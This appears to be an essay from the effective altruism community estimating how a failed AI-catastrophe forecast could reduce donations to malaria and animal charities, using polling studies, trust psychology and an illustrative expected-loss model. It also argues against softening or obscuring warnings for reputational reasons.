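Officials may care more about who they are seen with than about whether a charity is effective. A health minister deciding whether to accept free bed nets has little reason to think about AI. But an aide deciding whether to meet somebody from a pandemic-preparedness group might care a good deal about its link to people who wrongly predicted a catastrophe, because the group is also asking officials to trust a warning.

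### Tests of how the movement presents itself

The researchers who run Pulse have also tested how people respond to different descriptions of the movement and its causes. In one experiment, about 1,400 American adults read either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause. For AI, the moderate version described making advanced systems safe through research and regulation, and the controversial one mentioned human extinction. People generally liked the controversial versions less. The difference was large for farm animals, where one version included a call to end factory farming, and close to zero for pandemics.

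In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated AI safety at 6.0 out of 7 on average, effective giving at 5.65 and longtermism at 4.75. AI safety was also more popular than effective altruism itself. Forecasters on the prediction site Manifold had thought effective giving would probably be more popular than AI safety, and they got four of six such questions wrong.

AI safety is popular enough, at least with the British public, that it might improve the reputation of effective altruism's other causes rather than harm it. But the participants rated each idea separately, and someone can like the idea of safe AI and still think that a particular group of forecasters raised a false alarm. If people did come to think that, AI safety's popularity might help the cause survive without helping the people who had argued for it.

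A more useful experiment would show some people a movement mainly concerned with AI and others a movement with many causes. The researchers proposed one in *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, their funding application on Manifund, a public funding site. Their updates report other findings, including that slogans with the phrase "doing good better" did consistently worse than those without it. In March 2025 they planned to compare the broad movement with AI safety in more detail, and about nine months later they were still developing such studies. They don't appear to have published a result since.

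Even that experiment would measure how people react to a focus on AI, not to a failed forecast. To test spillover, researchers could tell some participants that a prominent AI forecast had failed and not tell others. Half of each group would also learn that a malaria charity had connections with the forecasters. Everyone would then divide a real sum of money between that charity and an unrelated one, such as an animal shelter. If news of the failure reduced donations to the malaria charity only among people who knew of the connection, that would be direct evidence that blame had spread. The experiment would cost little compared with the sums at stake, although an immediate reaction might not last until people next donate.

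### Dishonesty and bad judgement

FTX may also be a misleading comparison because Bankman-Fried committed fraud, whereas an honest forecaster who gets a date wrong has only misjudged the evidence. Psychologists have found that people draw different conclusions from dishonesty than from honest mistakes.

In 1979 Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed an explanation. People expect an honest person hardly ever to steal, but know that a thief behaves honestly most of the time, so they infer a great deal from one theft. They judge ability the other way round. A good chess player can lose to a beginner on a bad day, but a beginner can't play like a grandmaster, so people learn less from a single defeat than from a single brilliant game. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston tested this idea in 1987 and found that people gave more weight to bad behaviour when judging someone's honesty, and to good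 performances when judging intelligence.

Those experiments measured opinions of one person and didn't test whether distrust spread to that person's colleagues. But there is another reason to expect distrust to spread further after dishonesty than after bad forecasts. If a charity evaluator's staff had lied about one thing, donors would have to question every number they published. Staff who were only bad at predicting technological progress could still produce an excellent count of malaria deaths. People often make this distinction, as when they trust a surgeon who has poor judgment about the stock market.

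By this reasoning, a failed AI forecast should do less harm to other causes than a fraud of similar prominence. But the gap narrows because the movement, unlike the surgeon, asks people to trust its judgement across many fields. The forecasts also came from organisations that speak for the movement, whereas the fraud was the work of a donor and a few colleagues, so the failure would be more typical of the movement, in Loken and John's terms.

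People could also see a mistaken forecast as a moral failing. Some critics already suspect that people exaggerate the danger of AI for money or influence, and effective altruists' financial ties to AI companies make that suspicion easy to spread. If evidence emerged that forecasters had privately doubted their own dates while using them publicly to raise money, their honesty would be in question. The FTX scandal would then be a much better guide to how donors might react, because they would have the same reason to ask what else the movement had misrepresented.

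How the forecasters responded could influence whether people saw a failed warning as an honest mistake or as dishonesty. In 2004 Peter Kim and colleagues showed students a job interview with an accountant accused of getting a client's tax return wrong. An apology restored more trust than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of breaking them on purpose. A forecaster who was honestly wrong about 2030 would therefore probably do best to admit it plainly, before anyone had reason to suspect a cover-up. The malaria charities would have nothing to apologise for, and might do better to keep talking about malaria.

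## How large the loss could be and whether it should change what is said

Multiplying five numbers gives a rough figure for what the other causes stand to lose:

*expected loss* = *P* × *M* × *S* × *F* × *Y*

*P* is the chance that people judge the AI warnings to have failed, and *M* is the money the other causes receive each year. *S* is the share of that money given by donors who connect those causes with the warnings. *F* is the fraction by which these donors cut their giving, and *Y* is how many years the cut lasts.

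Suppose *P* is 30%, *M* is $1 billion, *S* is 10%, *F* is 20% and *Y* is three years. Donors who connect the causes then give $100 million a year. If the warnings fail, they cut their giving by $20 million a year, or $60 million in all. A 30% chance of losing $60 million is an expected loss of $18 million. If *S* is 60% and *F* is 40%, with the other inputs unchanged, the loss after a failure is $720 million and the expected loss is $216 million. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured most of them.

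According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes that year and expects them to save about 86,000 lives, or one for every $5,000. The best charities do better than this average, which includes research and other grants not mainly meant to prevent deaths. At the average rate, $18 million would save about 3,600 lives and $216 million would save about 43,000.

Those figures are probably too high, even if all the lost money would have gone to health, because GiveWell would presumably drop its least cost-effective grants first. Earlier in 2026 GiveWell lowered its bar for funding a programme from eight times its benchmark to six. It estimates that this may allow about $90 million in grants this year that it might not otherwise have made. GiveWell could cover a shortfall of $18 million by making fewer of those grants.

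### Which numbers matter most

Doubling any one of the five inputs doubles the result, so the inputs that could be wrong by the largest factor matter most. The ranges below are guesses, and each row changes one input while keeping the others at their values in the $18 million example.

| Input | Range | Expected loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that people judge the warnings to have failed | 10–60% | $6–36 million | Forecasts of AI progress, but none of the public's verdict |
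| Yearly money to other causes | $1–2 billion | $18–36 million | Published totals |
| Share from donors who connect the causes | 2–60% | $3.6–108 million | Surveys of the public, not of large donors |
| Fall in those donors' giving | 5–40% | $4.5–36 million | Donations after FTX |
| Years the fall lasts | 1–6 | $6–36 million | Almost none for charities |

The yearly total is the best documented figure. By Moore's estimates, global health and animal welfare together received about $1.2 billion in 2025, so $1 billion is slightly low for that year. It may be much too low for 2026, when GiveWell's grants alone could pass $1 billion. But much of the increase comes from Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI safety. It might change its mind about AI, but it already knows about the connection between AI safety and these other causes.

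The share of money from donors who connect the causes, *S*, is the most uncertain input, and surveys of ordinary donors would estimate it poorly. In 2025, 39 people or foundations each gave GiveWell $1 million or more. Together they gave $360 million of the $496 million donated through GiveWell, which could identify about 35,000 donors. If only those 39 connected malaria charities with AI warnings, they would make up 0.1% of donors, but *S* would be 73%. Moore finds that a small share of donors also gives much of the money at nearly all the movement's other fundraising organisations.

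GiveWell's records also give a rough idea of how far giving might fall. Its reporting year ends in January, so its 2022 figures include the first few months after FTX collapsed. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of donors and the total from people giving less than $10,000 both fell by 11%. But larger donors gave about 6% more, and the overall total rose from $205 million to $214 million. These figures exclude Coefficient Giving's grant commitments, so those commitments can't have hidden a general collapse in giving.

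FTX may not have caused even the fall among small donors, whose numbers had dropped by 14% the year before. Rising share prices in 2023 may also have hidden some loss of support among large donors. Still, the $216 million example requires total giving to fall by 24% for three years, and GiveWell had no comparable fall after a scandal far more shameful than a bad forecast.

Comparing causes is less helpful. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* calculated that between 2022 and 2024 grants fell by 9% in global health, 23% in animal welfare and 13% in work on the long-term future. Those totals depend heavily on what a few foundations had planned to spend, so the differences are weak evidence about reputation.

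The inputs aren't independent either, because the large donors most likely to know about the connection may also be the hardest to put off. If donors who supply 60% of the money make the connection but cut their giving by only 5%, the expected loss is $27 million. The expected loss would reach $216 million only if the best-informed donors reacted more strongly than anyone did in the first example.

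### Losses and gains outside the sum

The formula covers only existing donors. Someone who earns $80,000 and gives away a tenth of it for 30 years gives $240,000, so losing 100 such people before they start would cost $24 million, more than the whole $18 million. The loss would be smaller than that if some of them would have stopped giving early or would find a malaria charity without the movement's help. But in the year after FTX collapsed, new pledges fell steeply while donations through GiveWell rose slightly, so lost recruits could easily be the larger part of the damage. Lost access to policymakers is harder to estimate in dollars. It would matter most to people working on pandemics and farm-animal laws, who need governments to act.

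The other causes might also gain if the forecasters turn out to be right. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, used to oversee its work on global health and was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. In his letter for 2025, he wrote that he had been struck by how much more accurate the people with short timelines had been than he was. Donors might react in the same way. Suppose there is a 30% chance that events vindicate the forecasters, and that the donors who connect the causes would then give 10% more for three years. The expected gain is $9 million, half of the $18 million loss. It would have to come from correct forecasts of AI progress or of smaller disasters, because extinction would leave no donors.

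Money could also move from AI to the other causes. Berger says Coefficient Giving still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". The funder spent roughly $500 million on catastrophic risks in 2025. If it lost confidence in its AI work and moved a tenth of that sum to health and animals, those causes would gain $50 million a year. In the first example they lose $20 million a year after a failure, so they would end up with more money than before. In the second they lose $240 million a year, and the transfer would replace only about a fifth of that. Coefficient Giving might instead spend the money on pandemics, or not spend it at all.

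### The cost of one more warning

The $18 million is the expected cost of all the AI warnings that donors associate with the movement. Withholding another article would save less than that, because the open letters, books and scenarios already exist.

In the first example, each percentage point added to the chance of a perceived failure costs the other causes $600,000, so an article that raises the chance from 30% to 30.1% costs them $60,000. In the second example, the same article costs them $720,000. A famous book with a date in its title might raise the chance by several percentage points.

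The expected loss also depends on who makes the forecast. If the head of a malaria charity publicly endorsed a forecast of AGI by 2030, more of the charity's donors would connect the charity with AI, though the forecast would be no more likely to fail. If those donors' share of the money rose from 10% to 15%, the expected loss would rise from $18 million to $27 million.

MacAskill makes a version of this marginal argument in his memo *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He thinks the movement will be controversial whatever it does, partly because of FTX and partly because of hostility to its billionaire donors, to a Californian AI safety bill and to Sam Altman's brief removal from OpenAI. Further controversy would therefore do less harm, which he finds "liberating". In *Variously Effective Altruism*, Mowshowitz goes further, calling the brand so toxic that people use the label as a political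 accusation. He mostly blames how the movement treats people who disagree with it, and says its preoccupation with public relations began long before FTX.

If they are right, many of the people who would object to the movement have already left or never joined. But the disputes they mention took place mainly among journalists, politicians and people in technology. Most of the public has never heard of effective altruism, so they have not yet formed an opinion of it.

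Being unpopular is also different from being unreliable. MacAskill's model is Peter Singer, whose moral views have offended people for fifty years, but hardly anyone he offends concludes that he gets his facts wrong. A failed forecast would give people a new complaint, about the movement's judgement of facts, and GiveWell's donors depend on that judgement more than on the movement's popularity.

Small costs can also add up. If a hundred people each publish an article that adds a tenth of a point, the articles together add ten points and cost the other causes $6 million in the first example, though each one alone makes almost no difference.

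### Whether a 10% chance is enough

In the discussion under Bouchard's December post, Mjreard accepted that the movement would lose some credibility but thought the loss worth bearing. Mjreard argued that a 10% chance this decade of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, was enough to justify the movement's current work. The movement had only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year to devote to something so important, and Mjreard believed nobody else was doing effective work on it. Mjreard would have liked to hedge more if the movement were larger.

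The commenter Arepo replied that this could be "dangerously wrong", because the same people and money might otherwise reduce the risk of nuclear war or improve international relations. Mjreard answered that an expected-value calculation already includes those alternatives, and that neglecting AI would do harm in the 10% of cases where AI was coming.

Arepo then replied that 10% might not settle the matter, because the answer also depends on when transformative AI would arrive if not this decade, how likely other catastrophes are, and how bad they would be. Arepo thought it reasonable to believe that other catastrophes carry a risk of 1–2% a year, and that a collapse of civilisation might be nearly half as bad as extinction. On those figures, the risk over ten years is about 10–18%, which is as bad as a 5–9% chance of extinction.

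Mjreard's 10% is the chance that transformative AI arrives, so it must be multiplied by the chance that the AI then destroys humanity. If that chance is 20%, the risk of extinction from AI this decade is 2%, well below Arepo's range. If it is 70%, as Kokotajlo believes, the risk is 7%, within that range. A 10% chance of transformative AI is therefore enough to justify some work on AI, but not to show that the movement has the balance right.

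The balance also depends on how much an extra dollar achieves. Mjreard goes too far in claiming that nobody else was doing effective work, which would be a strong reason to favour AI if it were true. MacAskill writes in a memo that some employers offer new technical safety researchers around $1 million a year, including shares. There is a stronger case for spending the movement's money on people who work on neglected parts of AI policy.

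Arepo also worried that some AI safety proposals would themselves cause harm, citing calls to race China, sabotage rival countries' AI projects and bomb data centres. Mjreard replied that two of the people making these proposals were only describing what would follow from their strategies, and that very little of the movement's money went to any of the proposals. Arepo called the first defence "grossly disingenuous", because Yudkowsky had written about airstrikes as something that needed to happen. The second defence is better, because donations to laboratory research on AI safety don't fund airstrikes.

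David T's objection applies to more of the movement's actual work. He wrote that even a pause passed by an elected legislature could do serious harm if the AI it stopped would have been harmless and useful to medical researchers. He also pointed out that the movement's supporters had donated both to a charity that became a commercial AI developer and to lobbyists trying to stop AI development. Both donations might have been mistakes, but he found it implausible that both were good.

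His objection also affects the case for accepting the reputational damage. About 8 billion people are alive, so warnings that cut the chance of extinction by one in two million would save an expected 4,000 lives, slightly more than the 3,600 lost in the first example. To offset the loss in the second example, the warnings would have to cut the chance by about one in 190,000. Anyone confident that the warnings help will find either condition easy to meet, even without counting future generations.

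But it is hard to be confident that the warnings lowered the risk. If they encouraged companies and governments to race, as Marcus believes, they may have raised the chance of extinction by one in two million instead. Nobody can measure a change that small, or even tell whether it is an increase or a decrease. The figures show that a modest reputational loss isn't a good reason to abandon a warning that does some good, but they don't show that any particular warning does.

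### Reputation as a reason to soften a warning

Suppose a researcher believes there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI system will cause a disaster. She testifies before a legislature that would require independent audits if it thought the chance was above 5%. She fears that a false alarm would hurt malaria charities, so she says 2%, and the legislators vote against the audits. She has made their decision for them, without their knowledge, by giving them a number she doesn't believe.

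A false alarm about AI would harm children at risk of malaria, who have no say in what AI researchers publish. They lose bed nets if a researcher's warning is wrong, although she is the one who gets the attention if it is right. That is a real reason for care, especially for someone at an organisation such as Giving What We Can, which raises money for many causes. But it doesn't justify misleading everyone else, including the children's families and governments, about the danger of an AI catastrophe, which would kill the children too.

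Duties to the public and to the charities' beneficiaries conflict less often than this example suggests. An exaggerated warning misinforms the public and puts the charities' income at greater risk, so both duties are reasons not to issue it. The duties conflict only when a warning is accurate but likely to look wrong later.

MacAskill opposes judging what people say by its effect on the movement's brand. He thinks members adopted this "PR mentality" after FTX collapsed, that it failed to improve the brand, and that people who stop focusing on what is true will end up working on the wrong things. Some evidence suggests that image management can itself reduce trust. Two months before the collapse, Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, attacked MacAskill and his allies for relying on marketing and brand management. Critics who expect spin will suspect it just as readily when a statement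 is cautious.

In *"PR" is corrosive; "reputation" is not*, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, argues that people who try to manage "PR concerns" end up doing harmful and confused things, whereas people who guard their reputation or honour choose some fixed standards and try to be known for keeping them. In a comment on the movement's forum, she wrote that she wanted a community whose members "say what they think is true" and attend to the parts of their reputation that they actually care about.

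For a forecaster, such a standard might be to state the probability she believes and to publish her mistakes. She could then accept losing some admirers when she honestly gives an event a 10% chance and it doesn't happen. But Salamon's distinction is about protecting one's own good name. A malaria charity can keep all its standards and still lose donors over someone else's forecast, so it may have grounds to complain even if the forecaster was honest.

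### Silence, careful wording and a separate name

Speakers who want to protect the other causes have several options, and some are much easier to defend than others.

Staying silent about AI risk does no harm when the speaker has nothing to add. A malaria charity that never mentions AI deprives nobody of information, since people can hear about AI risk almost anywhere. But a researcher who finds that a system is dangerous and says nothing may be withholding something that nobody else knows. Silence may also do harm when the warning is already familiar, if the speaker's expertise would make legislators take it seriously.

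Careful wording can make a warning more accurate as well as safer for the speaker. Replacing "AI will kill us" with "I think there is a 10% chance" is an improvement if the speaker believes the chance is 10%. MacAskill writes in a footnote to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that people who care about truth can still choose words with the listener's likely reaction in mind and try to prevent misunderstandings.

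Wording is deceptive when it leaves listeners with a belief the speaker doesn't share. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% and says only that disaster "can't be ruled out" has said nothing false, but many listeners will take it to mean something like one in a thousand. Mjreard wanted people to go back to stressing their uncertainty, as they had before ChatGPT, but was open to the idea that so much modesty would make them less effective if AI really was coming. That risk is a reason to state the 10% firmly and explain why it is enough to act on, but not to raise the figure to 50%.

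Issuing AI warnings under a separate name protects the charities without withholding the warnings from anyone. The public hears the same probability from the same expert, but fewer donors connect it with bed nets. Halving the share of money that comes from donors who make the connection would save $9 million in the first example and $108 million in the second. Separation has drawbacks, though, and mustn't become concealment.

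A foundation that funds both kinds of work could also promise to make up part of the charities' losses. In the first example, covering the whole $60 million lost after a failure would take 6% of what Coefficient Giving has committed to GiveWell's grants. Children at risk of malaria would then not lose help because a researcher was honest. In the second example, covering the loss would take 72% of that commitment, and few foundations could afford to promise that much.
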